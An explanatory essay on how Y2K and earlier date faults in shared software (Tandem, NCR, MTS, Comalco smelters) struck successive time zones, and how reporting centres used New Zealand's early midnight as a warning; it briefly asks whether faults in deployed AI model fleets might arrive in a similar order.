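# The midnight 2000 time-zone sequence as an early warning of shared software failure

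## How a date fault moves across time zones

At midnight on 31 December 1999 New Zealand became the first industrialised country to enter the year 2000. London was 13 hours behind it and New York 18. For several years governments and companies had been repairing computers that stored only the last two digits of the year and so could not tell 2000 from 1900, a defect known as the Year 2000 problem, the millennium bug or Y2K. Nobody could be certain that the repairs had caught everything. Any remaining faults that acted at local midnight would appear in New Zealand first, giving everyone further west some hours' notice. "We are the guinea pig for the world," Jan Haynes of the New Zealand Media Resource Unit said in the Los Angeles Times' *World Turns to New Zealand for Timely Answers*. Governments and industries had built reporting centres to make use of the warning.

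Early reports from New Zealand were good. Basil Logan, who chaired the country's Y2K Readiness Commission, announced that the lights were still on, and CNNfn's *2000 dawns with few glitches* (1999) listed crowded phone lines as the only problem there. How much this could reassure London or New York depended on whether their computers had the same faults as New Zealand's, and on which clock would trigger those faults.

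### What goes wrong when 99 becomes 00

Leaving out the century made sense in the 1960s. Memory on an IBM computer then cost around a dollar per byte, according to *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, and a punched card held only 80 characters. Programmers did not expect their code to last until 2000, but much of it did, and newer programs often kept the two-digit format because they had to exchange data with the old ones.

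GAO's *Social Security Administration* (2000), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, gives a simple case of the resulting error. A pensioner born in 1925 has the birth year 25 on file. To find her age, a program subtracts that number from the current year:

- in 1999: 99 − 25 = 74
- in 2000: 00 − 25 = −25

The program now treats a 75-year-old woman as not yet born, so a later step that checks whether she is old enough for a pension cuts off benefits she already receives. The defect was already in the program, and the rollover (the moment a clock passes from one date to the next) was its trigger, the condition that makes a dormant fault take effect. This happened without any part breaking or anyone changing the program.

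Date faults could affect clocks as well as calculations. In *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, Martyn Thomas (2017), who led the consultancy Deloitte's international Y2K work for several years, describes a clock chip in personal computers that advanced only the two-digit year. The century was stored in a separate memory location, normally set to 19. Some versions of the start-up software corrected the century at the rollover. Others passed the operating system a date it could not accept, and the computer's date reverted to a day in 1980.

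Some Y2K faults appeared before midnight. *Background*, the opening chapter of a National Research Council study of the US Air Force's Y2K work, distinguishes system time (the current time) from functional time (the range of dates a job involves). A program that schedules cargo three months ahead has to handle dates in 2000 from October 1999. Slot machines at three Delaware racetracks, which looked three days ahead, were already rejecting bets on 30 December, according to CNNfn. A timetable of midnights can therefore help predict when faults that depend on the current date will appear, but not faults that depend on dates in the data.

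### Why copies fail together

Machines normally break down at different times. A disk wears out in one office and an odd input stops a program in another, so a spare machine is a sensible precaution. If the main machine and the spare each have a one in a thousand chance of failing on a given night, independently of each other, both fail on one night in a million. A date fault removes that independence. Two copies of a program compute the same wrong answer from the same date and data, so if the main machine fails, the spare almost certainly fails with it. Thomas quotes a 1999 warning from the International Y2K Cooperation Center, a body under United Nations auspices, that "Redundancy is no help here" for the small computers that control industrial machinery, because the backup had a similar design.

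A shared fault is one defect present in many copies of a system, so the same trigger makes all of them fail. A fleet is all the deployed copies of one system. Y2K was a great many shared faults, since programmers had taken the same shortcut in unrelated programs, and those programs failed in different ways. Where one returned −25, another might drop the minus sign. The Senate Special Committee gives 93 years as a possible answer for the interval from July 1998 to July 2005, which is 05 minus 98 with the minus sign dropped. So a smooth rollover in one fleet was only weak evidence about another, even though both faced the same date.

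Uniform software also has an advantage, though Air Force staff quoted in the National Research Council's *Background* disagreed about uniformity. An information-warfare specialist, who was concerned with attackers rather than dates, warned that with fully standardised software "one hole gets you in everywhere". Staff who had to distribute software complained that servers ran so many different versions that they could not send out updates in any rational way. Both seem to have been right. If every copy has the same fault, a repair that works on one should work on the rest, which is much of the reason for watching the first copy to fail.

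### Local time and UTC

GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* warned that many computer systems worldwide could malfunction at 12:01 on New Year's morning. But 12:01 came 18 hours earlier in Auckland than in New York. Local time is Universal Time (UTC), which is the same everywhere, plus or minus an offset for the zone. That night New Zealand was at UTC+13 and New York at UTC−5. Most people in 1999 still called UTC Greenwich Mean Time (GMT), and pilots and soldiers called it Zulu.

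Suppose an airline runs the same faulty program in Auckland, London and New York. If the program uses the local clock, the Auckland copy fails at 11:00 UTC on 31 December, the London copy at 00:00 UTC on 1 January and the New York copy at 05:00 UTC. The failure appears to travel west, although nothing passes from one machine to the next. Each copy already had the fault, and local midnight sets it off at a different time in each city, a pattern known here as a staggered trigger. If the program uses UTC instead, all three copies fail in the same second, at one in the afternoon in Auckland, midnight in London and seven in the evening in New York.

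Some of the most closely watched systems that night ran on UTC. Route Fifty's *Readying for 2000* (1998) reported a year in advance that all American air traffic control computers would roll over at midnight GMT, and Nextgov's *Air traffic control rolls through Zulu time* (1999) reported that they did so successfully, at 7 p.m. in Washington. The day before, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had begun rushing to repair a newly found Y2K fault at its 21 en route control centres, which handle aircraft between airports. The union representing the equipment's maintenance technicians said the fault could have wiped flight data from controllers' screens. If the fault had still been there at the rollover, it would have affected all 21 centres at the same moment, so none could have warned the others.

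Command systems at the American military's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii also passed into 2000 at midnight GMT, which was two in the afternoon of 31 December in Honolulu, according to Nextgov's *'Zulu' hour at Pacific Fleet uneventful* (1999). Nextgov inferred from the uneventful rollover that the worldwide command network had most likely come through as well. The inference is reasonable for identical systems, but it came too late to be a warning. The thirteen hours of calm in New Zealand had not tested how any of these systems would behave at midnight GMT.

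When a date fault strikes every time zone at the same moment, places further east can't warn the rest, but people can still find and repair it in advance. Route Fifty's *FAA corrects system bug, averts holiday travel crisis* (1997) describes such a case. The FAA used 450 identical Hewlett-Packard workstations, at 80 towers and control centres, to predict where air traffic would build up. Their clocks counted quarter-seconds, and in June 1996 the manufacturer's engineers found that the count would exceed 31 bits at 14:49 GMT on 2 November 1997. The system would have stopped at once in New York, where it was 9:49 in the morning, and in Los Angeles, where it was 6:49. When the FAA set the clock forward on a test machine, every numerical value for flight information turned negative. Hewlett-Packard's first patch repaired the operating system, but a full test in September 1997 crashed the traffic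 program itself. Programmers then read through 1.3 million lines of code, corrected 150,000 and finished on 22 October, eleven days before the deadline. The repair worked, though they were still nervous on the day because they had never been able to take the whole system down for a complete test.

In the summer before Y2K, the Global Positioning System (GPS) had a date rollover that happened at the same moment worldwide. Its satellites broadcast a week number that runs from 0 to 1023 and then restarts, and the United States Naval Observatory's *GPS Week Number Rollover* gives the time of the restart as 23:59:47 UTC on 21 August 1999. Commercial Motor's *GPS error limited to faults in Japan* reports that hundreds of drivers in Japan saw bizarre symbols on their navigation sets and that one manufacturer, Pioneer, took about 600 calls, while British hauliers abroad had no trouble. The rollover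 reached Japan and Britain together, so the fault did not strike in the east and die out before Europe, as a map of the failures might suggest. Whether a receiver failed depended on its make and age, so the pattern reflects who owned old receivers more than it reflects time zones.

### The timetable of midnights

For faults that did follow the local date, the order of arrival on the night was this:

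| Place | Offset from UTC | Local midnight in UTC | Hours after New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiribati (Millennium Island) | +14 | 10:00, 31 December | −1 |
| New Zealand | +13 | 11:00, 31 December | 0 |
| Sydney | +11 | 13:00, 31 December | 2 |
| Tokyo | +9 | 15:00, 31 December | 4 |
| Hong Kong | +8 | 16:00, 31 December | 5 |
| Moscow | +3 | 21:00, 31 December | 10 |
| Paris | +1 | 23:00, 31 December | 12 |
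| London | 0 | 00:00, 1 January | 13 |
| New York | −5 | 05:00, 1 January | 18 |
| Los Angeles | −8 | 08:00, 1 January | 21 |

Reports from the time agree with these figures. ATM Marketplace (1999) put New Zealand's midnight at 6 a.m. in New York, and the Los Angeles Times put it at 3 a.m. in California. Counting from New Zealand's standard time, UTC+12, gives 17 hours for New York, an hour too few, because it leaves out summer time. The time-zone rules in FreeBSD, an operating system, set New Zealand's clocks an hour ahead from early October to mid-March. The amount of warning for any fault of this kind therefore depends on the season. In July 1999, with New Zealand on winter time and the northern countries on summer time, London would have had 11 hours and New York 16.

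Kiribati entered 2000 first because in 1995 it had moved the international date line around its eastern islands so that the whole country could share one date. Rivals for the title of first into 2000 still resented the move, as the Christian Science Monitor's *South Pacific battles for Y2K bragging rights* shows. The extra hour was of little practical use as a warning because Millennium Island, which the Associated Press' *So far, so good with Y2K* (1999) noted was normally uninhabited, had no power stations or banks to observe.

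### Sentinel, lead time and response time

A sentinel is a copy or place that meets the trigger early and that people watch for the benefit of the rest. It also has to be similar enough to the others for its results to apply to them. Bob LaRue, who managed Y2K work at the California utility Pacific Gas & Electric, told the Los Angeles Times that the industry had picked New Zealand, Australia, Israel, South Africa and Britain as early-warning sites because their preparations resembled those in the United States. He thought news from a country that had done less repair work would not be very relevant. Some suppliers of computer components, especially Japanese ones, sent technicians to New Zealand to monitor their own equipment and report home. The FAA's test machine was also a sentinel, but it met the trigger early because its clock was set forward, not because it was farther east.

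Lead time is the interval between the trigger reaching the sentinel and reaching a later copy. For a fault that follows local time, it is the difference between the two UTC offsets, so it is 13 − 0 = 13 hours from New Zealand to London and 13 − (−5) = 18 hours from New Zealand to New York. Copies in the same fleet therefore have different lead times, such as two hours in Sydney and 21 in Los Angeles. For a fault that follows UTC, the lead time between any two correctly set clocks is zero.

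Response time is how long people need to notice a failure, report it, find a remedy, send it out and apply it. A warning helps only the copies of the software whose lead time is longer than that. Noticing a date failure can be hard because unrelated faults can look like one. Just before midnight in the Chatham Islands, which run 45 minutes ahead of the rest of New Zealand, a reporter's satellite call dropped out live on national radio. According to RNZ (2024), the dropout had nothing to do with the date, but listeners could not have known that. The New Zealand Herald reported that within hours, thousands of people in Central Otago lost power for about an hour and the police computer went down for 15 minutes. The grid operator suspected a line problem, and the police outage turned out to be planned. Anyone watching from London had to wait for somebody in New Zealand to work this out, which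 used up part of London's 13-hour lead time.

What did the early hours of that night show, and what did they miss? When does a failure at a sentinel leave the rest of the fleet enough time to act? Would faults in artificial intelligence arrive in any such order? A company that offers one AI model to the public runs many copies of the same trained network, so the copies are a fleet and a defect in the model is a fault they all share. The trigger could be anything from a date or a news event to an update from the developer, and it is not obvious that any of these would reach one copy hours before the next.

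## Four date faults that moved west before 2000

Before planners looked to New Zealand for early warning in 1999, at least four date faults had already moved west from one time zone to the next, and some of the later zones had escaped them. *Computer-Related Risks* (Neumann, 1995) describes all four in a chapter that Peter Neumann kept updating until January 2000. He also moderated the RISKS Forum, an online digest where engineers and programmers reported computer failures, and many of his cases began as a paragraph or two from someone close to the event. The reports cover what failed and at what hour better than they cover who told whom, although the value of an early failure depends heavily on that communication.

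### Tandem computers at three in the afternoon

Tandem, an American manufacturer, sold computers with duplicate parts to businesses that needed them to run without interruption. Banks ran cash machines and card payments on them. At 3 p.m. on Sunday 1 November 1992, the clocks in Tandem's CLX computers in New Zealand went wrong. The RISKS Digest (1992) reprinted an account by Randall Jackson of Computerworld New Zealand, who counted five CLX installations in the country. Westpac's cash machines crashed at the same time as EFTPOS, the network that carries card payments from shop tills.

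The defect was in the microcode, the lowest layer of instructions inside the processor. Ken Hennessy, chief manager of Electronic Transfer Services (ETSL), which ran EFTPOS, told Jackson that "a bit seemed to fall off the field" and that the timers took the date back to December 1983. John Simms, Tandem's manager in New Zealand, said the processor had misread its internal clock at a rollover and would have done so again in 2001 without a repair. Those dates suggest a counter that fills up and starts again, because December 1983 and November 1992 are just under nine years apart and another interval of that length ends in 2001. A 48-bit count of microseconds would fit, since it lasts 8.9 years, but Simms did not explain how the clock stored the time. The count must have followed local time, since the failure reached other countries hours later.

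The harm was modest because it was a Sunday. Supermarkets and petrol stations were affected most. One of the largest stores in the Foodstuffs group took a quarter of its business through EFTPOS, and its customers complained about the fees for paying by cheque instead. BP went back to paper slips but could no longer hand out cash.

Machines in Australia failed next, then those in Asia. Hennessy believed that Japan was "a hell of a mess". ETSL had contracts in Australia and was in touch with people there, who began to notice the problem and contacted Tandem, whose American staff then joined in. Sydney reached 3 p.m. two hours after New Zealand, at 5 p.m. New Zealand time. If the Australians called Tandem only after their own machines had failed, those two hours had passed before the Americans started work, at about eight on Saturday evening in California.

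Meanwhile ETSL had devised its own workaround, setting its clocks back two years to 1990, well before the moment that caused the fault. Its staff then had to reconnect each of the other computers on the network and hope that the wrong date would not make the records impossible to reconcile. It did not, apparently because the day and month still matched. Card payments were working again in Wellington by 6:30 p.m. The Auckland computer came up at 9:40 p.m., and ETSL returned its clocks to 1992 in the early hours of Monday.

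Operators further west, where it was not yet 3 p.m., had two other workarounds. They could move the clock past 3 p.m. before the hour arrived and move it back afterwards, so that the clock never ran through 3 p.m. itself. Or they could let 3 p.m. come, do a cold start (restarting the machine from nothing and reloading its software), and then set the right time. A cold start interrupted the service, but at a moment the operators expected. Neither method required new software, and Tandem could explain either over the telephone.

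Jackson's two witnesses put the time of the remedy differently. Simms said that it took about four hours to work out an answer and then communicate it to customers, which could mean that Tandem had told everyone by 7 p.m. or that it only began telling them then. Hennessy said that Tandem had found a way round the problem "by midnight", nine hours after the first failure, if he meant midnight in New Zealand. Strictly the two statements don't conflict, because seven in the evening is also before midnight. But they draw the line between spared and unspared zones in different places. Summer time was in force in the same places as at the end of 1999, so the lead times were the same:

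| Place | 3 p.m. local, in New Zealand time | Lead time | If the remedy came at 7 p.m. | If it came at midnight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 5 p.m. | 2 hours | too late | too late |
| Tokyo | 7 p.m. | 4 hours | no margin | too late |
| Hong Kong, Singapore | 8 p.m. | 5 hours | 1 hour to spare | too late |
| Delhi | 10:30 p.m. | 7½ hours | 3½ hours to spare | too late |
| Moscow | 1 a.m. | 10 hours | 6 hours to spare | 1 hour to spare |
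| Paris | 3 a.m. | 12 hours | 8 hours to spare | 3 hours to spare |
| London | 4 a.m. | 13 hours | 9 hours to spare | 4 hours to spare |
| New York | 9 a.m. | 18 hours | 14 hours to spare | 9 hours to spare |

Europe and America were safe under either figure. According to Jackson, Tandem advised all its users there and prevented their systems from crashing. The disagreement affects only the Asian mainland. Neumann reports that failures appeared in succeeding time zones for four hours, which would make Japan the last country hit and spare Hong Kong. The trouble in Japan doesn't show which estimate is right, because Tokyo would have had no time to act even under the shorter one.

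Fixes were also slow to spread from one place to another. Wellington was running again half an hour before 3 p.m. in Tokyo, so by then a workaround existed that would have protected Japanese machines, but nobody got it to them in time. Even within ETSL, Auckland came back more than three hours after Wellington.

Tandem users had a similar problem the year before. Neumann lists a bug that hung Tandem systems worldwide at 4:22 p.m. local time on 27 August 1991. That trigger would also have reached New Zealand long before Europe, 11 hours ahead of London at that time of year. "Worldwide" suggests that the early failures did not prevent the later ones, though the manufacturer was the same as in 1992 and the lead time almost as long.

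### NCR cash machines and a late leap-year fault

Two months after the Tandem failure, another date fault, a leap-year error in NCR cash machines, affected bank customers in New Zealand. The error had caused no trouble on 29 February 1992 or for ten months afterwards. A program that numbers the days of the year from 1 to 365 may get past 29 February without trouble and fail only when it has to handle a 366th day or move on from one. Leap-year errors persisted, and one stopped petrol pumps in New Zealand as late as 2024.

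Neumann gives the time as midnight on 31 December 1992 and elsewhere dates the blocked machines to 1 January 1993, so the trigger was the end of the leap year. ASB, a regional bank, had several thousand transactions rejected. At TSB, another regional bank, the fault affected 1,500 customers in Taranaki.

From midnight until 10 a.m., ASB's machines corrupted the magnetic stripe on each card they handled, and anyone who then tried a second transaction found the card blocked. This delay made the fault hard to notice, because a customer who drew cash just after midnight would have had no reason to complain until the next attempt, perhaps hours later. Repairing the machines would stop them from corrupting more cards but would not by itself restore those already damaged.

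NCR "got a fix out fairly quickly, limiting the effect further west", in Neumann's words. He doesn't say when, but the two banks' recovery times give a rough idea. ASB's trouble ended at 10 a.m. and TSB's after noon. Midnight reached Sydney at 2 a.m. New Zealand time and Hong Kong at 5 a.m., so a mid-morning fix would have been too late for both. It would have arrived about three hours before midnight in Britain, which was 1 p.m. New Zealand time, and eight hours before midnight in New York. A fix at noon would have left Britain only an hour. NCR may have had a fix before the New Zealand banks finished applying it. "Limiting" fits any of these possibilities, and it is a weaker claim than Jackson's about Tandem, that users in Europe and America did not crash at all.

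Neumann, citing a report by Conrad Bullock, likened New Zealand to "the king's taster for clock problems". The comparison is imperfect because a king can delay his dinner until he sees how the taster is, but a bank in Sydney could not delay midnight. It could sometimes change the time on its computers, as ETSL had shown in November.

### The Michigan Terminal System and day 32,768

The third fault was older and did not involve New Zealand. The University of Michigan developed the Michigan Terminal System (MTS), an operating system for large shared computers that several other universities ran. MTS stored the date in a 16-bit word as a count of days from 1 March 1900.

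Sixteen bits can form 2^16 = 65,536 patterns. By the usual convention half of them stand for negative numbers, which leaves 2^15 − 1 = 32,767 as the largest positive one. Adding one more to a full counter carries a 1 into the bit that marks the sign:

- 15 November 1989: 0111 1111 1111 1111 = 32,767
- 16 November 1989: 1000 0000 0000 0000 = −32,768

These dates assume that 1 March 1900 is day 1. Read as a date, the second number is a day in 1810. Brian Randell reported from the University of Newcastle upon Tyne that its MTS crashed on 16 November. Five hours later the installations on the American east coast crashed, followed by others across the country. British and eastern American time differ by five hours in November, so the count followed each site's local date.

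A day count changes at midnight, so the crash in Newcastle presumably came just after midnight on Thursday, when it was seven o'clock on Wednesday evening on the American east coast. Someone at Newcastle would have had to notice the crash in the middle of the night, suspect the date and think of telephoning America. An operator there could then have set the date back, as ETSL would do three years later. Neumann calls the episode "a genuine (but unintentional) distributed time bomb", and the entry in his list of cases begins "Every MTS shuts down". So every site seems to have crashed, and whatever remedy the universities found came too late even for those with five hours' notice or somewhat more.

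They had had a much earlier hint. On 19 September 1989, 2^15 (32,768) days after 1 January 1900, a hospital computer system in Washington collapsed, and the hospital had to work by hand for a long period. Neumann's list puts the number of hospital systems that failed at 100. The hospital software and MTS were different programs that used the same shortcut, but their starting dates were 59 days apart, so the hospitals failed eight weeks before the universities, which left ample time for a repair. But the hint was useful only to someone who heard about the hospitals, understood that the day count had caused the failure, and knew that MTS counted its days in the same size of word from a date in early 1900. It would have been far easier to connect one MTS failure with another, but there the notice was only five hours.

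### Two aluminium smelters and day 366

In the last case, a date fault did lasting physical damage. The Tiwai Point smelter, at the southern end of New Zealand's South Island, and the Bell Bay smelter in Tasmania used the same control program, written by the computer staff of Comalco, the Australian aluminium company behind both plants. At the end of 1996, the program could not handle the 366th day of the leap year.

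A smelter makes aluminium in many cells, or pots, wired in series. In each cell, a current of around 100,000 amperes or more flows down from carbon anodes through alumina dissolved in molten salt at about 960 °C. The current splits the alumina and leaves liquid aluminium at the bottom. It also heats the cell, which has no separate heater to turn down, so the temperature rises when the current produces more heat than the walls lose.

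The control computer keeps the two in balance. It raises and lowers the anodes, because a wider gap has more resistance and produces more heat, and it regulates the supply of fresh alumina. When a cell runs short of alumina, a film of gas spreads under the anodes and impedes the current. The voltage across the cell can jump from four or five volts to thirty or more while the current, which the whole line shares, hardly changes, so the cell produces several times as much heat. If nobody corrects this, the bath melts the crust of frozen salt that protects the side walls and then attacks the lining. Operators can't turn down the current in one hot cell, because the other cells in the line depend on it.

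People had run such plants with far less automation. *A problem solved*, a 1977 New Zealand press item, reports that staff at New Zealand Aluminium Smelters measured each of the 408 pots every day or every shift. Before they had a machine to read the results, these often came too late for them to correct anything. Later systems monitored the cells continuously. At Boyne Smelters in Queensland, according to *Process Control Developments in the Potlines*, three levels of computers monitored and controlled every cell, and the buyers had looked for hardware with a high level of backup. Bearne (2009) describes Bell Bay's in-house system as having one computer per cell and a supervisory computer for every 16 cells. If the plants had a similar arrangement in 1996, a hardware fault would have affected one cell or a small group, but the date fault was in every computer.

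At Tiwai Point the computers all shut down at midnight and, in Neumann's account, production stopped in every potline. The current presumably kept flowing, since without it the cells would have cooled and set solid. Instead, five cells overheated beyond repair before staff could fix the problem that afternoon. David Brewer, the general manager, estimated that replacing them would cost more than NZ$1 million. Five is just over 1% of the 408 cells the plant had in 1977, so most of the plant came through twelve hours or more without its control program, perhaps because crews went back to tending the cells by hand.

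Two hours after the first shutdown the same thing happened at Bell Bay.

The sources disagree about which midnight this was. Neumann puts it at midnight on New Year's Eve 1996, which most readers would take to mean the start of 1997. *Y2K*, a set of lecture slides from the Mexican university ITAM, follows that reading and has the Tasmanian plant failing as Australia entered the new year. But Gifford (2000), in *Y2K monitor has its final fling today*, says both smelters crashed at midnight on 30 December 1996. Gifford's date fits the cause better. The 366th day of a leap year is 31 December, as Barton (1999), in *Y2K*, pointed out when he listed dangerous dates for 2000, and it begins at the midnight between 30 and 31 December. If the failure had come a day later, a program that could not handle day 366 would have controlled two smelters for that whole day before failing. Some leap-year faults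 do appear only at the end of the day, as NCR's had, so the later date is possible, but the earlier one is much more likely. Neumann's wording is also consistent with the earlier date, if he meant the midnight at which New Year's Eve began. If the earlier date is right, the failures came at 11:00 and 13:00 UTC on 30 December.

It would also have been an ordinary Monday night, and smelters run round the clock, so people would have been on shift at both plants and somebody could have answered a call from Tiwai Point. Neumann, Gifford and Wolf (1999) don't mention one, although Wolf's Reuters report, *Website to detail world's progress into Year 2000*, includes Clare Pinder, director of New Zealand's Y2K Readiness Commission, bringing up the smelters herself. All three accounts are brief and could easily have left out a telephone call, so this is weak evidence that nobody rang. If somebody did,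 the call did not keep the Tasmanian computers running, though it might have helped the crew look after the cells. The figure of five ruined cells is for Tiwai Point only.

Pinder told the story to show that New Zealanders had already given the world one warning. The warning applied to later leap years, but there is no record that it helped Bell Bay. Pinder mistakenly placed Bell Bay in Hobart, which is at the other end of Tasmania.

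### Why London escaped and Tasmania did not

Time-zone distance explains much of the difference. Sydney and Bell Bay were equally close to New Zealand in time, and Tandem's Australian customers fared no better than Comalco's smelter. But Tandem was able to save its customers 12 to 18 hours behind New Zealand. Only two plants are known to have run Comalco's program, so after the second failed there was no other known plant to warn. MTS falls in between. The American east coast had five hours, while Tandem needed four by Simms's estimate and nine on the latest reading of Hennessy's.

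The time difference would not have given Tandem enough time to protect users farther west if it had tried to repair the microcode first. Users needed only to be told to change the clock or restart the machine, and the microcode could be corrected later. The remedy at Tiwai Point took until the afternoon, at least twelve hours, so a smelter in Britain, 13 hours behind, would have had an hour at most to install it. Operators at Bell Bay might have kept its cells under control by setting the computers back one day before midnight arrived, if the program took the day number from a clock they could change. For that, someone at Tiwai Point would have had to guess within two hours that the date was to blame, though a total shutdown exactly at midnight was a strong clue.

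Tandem and NCR had some advantage as suppliers, since a supplier knows who its customers are and has staff to answer them. When a backup program from another manufacturer, Prime Computer, failed on leap day in 1992, a Saturday, the company's telephone support line was closed, so it probably heard fewer complaints than it would have on a weekday. But knowing whom to call was of little use without time to find out what to tell them. Comalco was better placed than any supplier, because its own staff had written the program and it knew exactly where the program ran, and the failure still repeated.

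The warning also has to travel by a route that the fault hasn't broken. On that same leap day, UUPC, a mail program for personal computers, hung the machines it ran on. Its author, Drew Derbyshire, traced the cause to a faulty date function in a programming library and tried to warn his users that Saturday. Neumann reports that Derbyshire sent the warning by email, and that many users saw it only on Sunday or Monday, when they found their computers stuck in the program that was supposed to fetch it. Tandem's customers still had working telephones, even though they could no longer rely on their clocks.

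Four cases can't show how often early failures save later sites, especially when the cases come from a collection of things that went wrong. A bank that avoided trouble by moving its clock at 2:55 p.m. would have had little reason to report it. The cases do give some idea of how little time later sites might have. In 1999 Neumann noted Indonesia's approach to Y2K as "wait to see what happens in New Zealand and fix it quickly". Jakarta would reach midnight six hours after New Zealand. Tandem's four hours would have left Indonesian operators two hours to hear of a remedy and apply it. If Tandem had really needed until midnight, its answer would have reached Jakarta three hours too late.

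## How reporting centres watched midnight cross the world on 31 December 1999

In 1992, word of the Tandem fault reached Europe and America in time because a few people in New Zealand, Australia and the United States happened to be in touch. For Y2K, governments and companies set up the contacts in advance. Senator Robert Bennett of Utah, who chaired the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, announced an American plan at a hearing on 2 October 1998 (transcript in *Emergency Planning for the Year 2000*, 1999). He called it a "First Alert" system. Midnight would move through the world's clocks "one hour at a time", he said, and it would be foolish not to use the notice. He said the east coast would get up to 17 hours' warning (in fact 18), Utah 19 and Hawaii almost a full day. Lacy Suiter, who directed disaster response at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA),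 said his staff were already working on the plan and had got the idea from the committee's staff.

Bennett was offering only a description of whatever went wrong in New Zealand, and he did not say how people would use it. Seventeen hours is a short time for moving heavy equipment. Earlier in the hearing, Christopher Dodd of Connecticut, the vice-chairman, had said that a utility in his state wanted to send trucks to the Caribbean to help with hurricane repairs, and that the barge would take about five days. Crews and generators would have to be in place before New Year's Eve. A warning from New Zealand could mainly help people already on site, who might reset a clock or call in more staff.

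### Centres in Wellington and Washington

In September 1999 the Y2K Readiness Commission (1999) announced that it would set up a Status Centre in the Beehive, a government building in Wellington. Basil Logan, its chairman, expected people to want to know what had failed, where and for how long, and "what is Y2K related and what is not". The Ministry for Emergency Management would collect reports of incidents of every kind, with help from 16 regional centres covering the whole country. The Commission would then judge which incidents the date had caused.

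Officials rehearsed several times. The first test ran from 10 p.m. on 8 September to 2 a.m. on the 9th. Some people were also worried about that date, 9/9/99, because old programs used strings of nines as a special marker. The test went well, according to the Ministry of Health's *Hospitals Well Prepared for the Millennium* (1999), and a second one involved some hospitals. Wellington Regional Council (1999) planned two more tests of its link to the national centre, on 24 November and 17 December, with a new incident report form.

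About 100 people gathered in the Beehive. The New Zealand Herald (1999) reported that 50 watched for the bug from the banquet hall, while 50 more were stationed two floors beneath the building to manage any disaster, whatever its cause. Paul Diamond, who broadcast from the bunker for RNZ, remembered a circular place with a confusing layout and at least one room of bunks. Bingham (1999) reported that the evening cost $100,000, presumably in New Zealand dollars. According to the Los Angeles Times, several of the world's financial markets would still be open at New Zealand's midnight, so the Commission protected its systems against hackers who might send out false reports of trouble.

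New Zealand's reports went to the International Y2K Cooperation Center, a small organisation in Washington. Officials from more than 120 countries had agreed at a United Nations meeting in December 1998 that they needed an international body to coordinate their work. The Center opened two months later under UN auspices, with World Bank money (International Y2K Cooperation Center, 2000). *Website to detail world's progress into Year 2000* gives its budget as $1 million. It ran the Global Status Watch, a website on which each country's Y2K coordinator filled in a standard form about energy, telecommunications, water, government services and other sectors. 159 countries took part. Anyone with an internet connection could look up a country, and the site was meant partly to stop rumours and panic.

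The American government's operation was much larger. President Clinton created the Information Coordination Center in June 1999, and by New Year's Eve it was what the Los Angeles Times' *Bug Watchers Scan Globe, Report All Systems Go* called a $50-million "nerve center". *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, puts its staff at about 175 to 200 and concludes that the centre did its job despite a late start and trouble with its reporting system during exercises in December.

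*Year 2000 Computing Challenge*, Willemssen's (2000) testimony to Congress for the auditors at GAO, describes how that reporting system worked. Federal agencies, states and industry bodies entered their status twice a day from 28 December to 7 January, and again whenever it changed significantly. Green meant normal, yellow meant reduced capacity or service, and red meant significantly reduced capacity. About 750 towns, counties and other localities reported directly. FEMA's regional offices contacted any state that had not reported, which was sensible because a missing report could mean either that there was nothing to report or that the state's telephones had failed.

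The centre followed news from abroad through the Global Status Watch, which one of its contractors had built and operated. It also received reports from the Departments of Defense and Transportation and from American embassies, each of which assessed its host country. John Koskinen, who chaired the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion and spoke for the centre, also joined telephone calls with other countries' coordinators. He later warned that the embassies could not check with private companies as thoroughly as officials could at home. Embassies could tell whether the lights and telephones worked in the capital, much as any other customer could.

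### The path of one report

Wellington's water supply ran normally on the night. Wellington Regional Council (2000) had enough staff on duty to operate it by hand and rapidly reduced their number in the early hours. But suppose that the controller of one pump had stopped at midnight. Under the arrangements that officials had published, the news would have travelled roughly like this:

1. The water staff start the pump by hand and report the failure to the regional monitoring centre, which Wellington Regional Council ran from the basement of the Beehive.
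2. The regional centre passes the report to the national monitoring centre, in the same building. (Telecom, the railways and the national electricity grid would skip the regional centre.)
3. The Readiness Commission compares the report with what people in the water industry are saying, and judges whether the date was to blame.
4. The Commission publishes its assessment on its own website and sends it by modem to the International Y2K Cooperation Center in Washington, where it appears in the Global Status Watch.
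5. At the American centre, officials from the Environmental Protection Agency, who look after drinking water, read the entry. They compare it with embassy and press reports and, if it seems important, make inquiries.
6. A waterworks manager in New York hears about it from the agency, from a press briefing or from one of the websites.

The manager would then need to know whether her own pumps had the same controller, but she could not find this out from the colour ratings. The ratings described the service a whole sector was providing and did not identify the machine that had failed. If Wellington's staff kept the water flowing by hand, they could properly report that everything was normal, even though a manager with 18 hours left to prepare would want to know about the failure.

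Reporters could add details in their own words, and some did. On 6 January, Kazakhstan told the Global Status Watch that staff at a power station had been running one process manually since 1 January, which was difficult because every power unit had 250 devices to control. The government had lacked the money to replace the systems. But Willemssen notes that no country reported that its faults had reduced capacity or service. In the American system, the director of the Information Coordination Center had encouraged people to use the space for remarks to mention other important incidents. Some wrote a good deal about minor anomalies, while others left the space empty.

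The twice-daily timetable could cause a further delay inside the United States. If a utility in New York worked around a fault and stayed green, its next routine report might be up to 12 hours away, but Los Angeles would reach midnight only three hours after New York. The utility could report sooner or telephone California, but the rules required an immediate report only when its status changed significantly.

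### Who could act on a warning

The American centre collected and checked information. The Senate Special Committee said it was "expressly not intended" to make decisions. Many senior officials from federal agencies sat there, and the committee thought this would have saved time in a crisis, because they could have spoken to each other directly and then instructed their own departments.

Those departments also had limited powers. FEMA normally sent help to a state only after the governor asked for it, as Suiter had told the senators in 1998. Koskinen had said at the same hearing that his council could not require industries to report how ready they were. New Zealand's Ministry for Emergency Management would coordinate responses involving several sectors, but it expected the power and telephone industries to organise their own repairs.

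The International Y2K Cooperation Center did not plan to send engineers around the world. Its director, Bruce McConnell, had told the Senate that a Y2K emergency would be "widespread and simultaneous", so countries might have no help to spare for each other. He wanted them to be self-reliant. The warning system depended on failures arriving one after another, but those failures could still overlap. London would have time to hear about a fault in New Zealand before its own midnight, but New Zealand's engineers would not have time to finish dealing with it.

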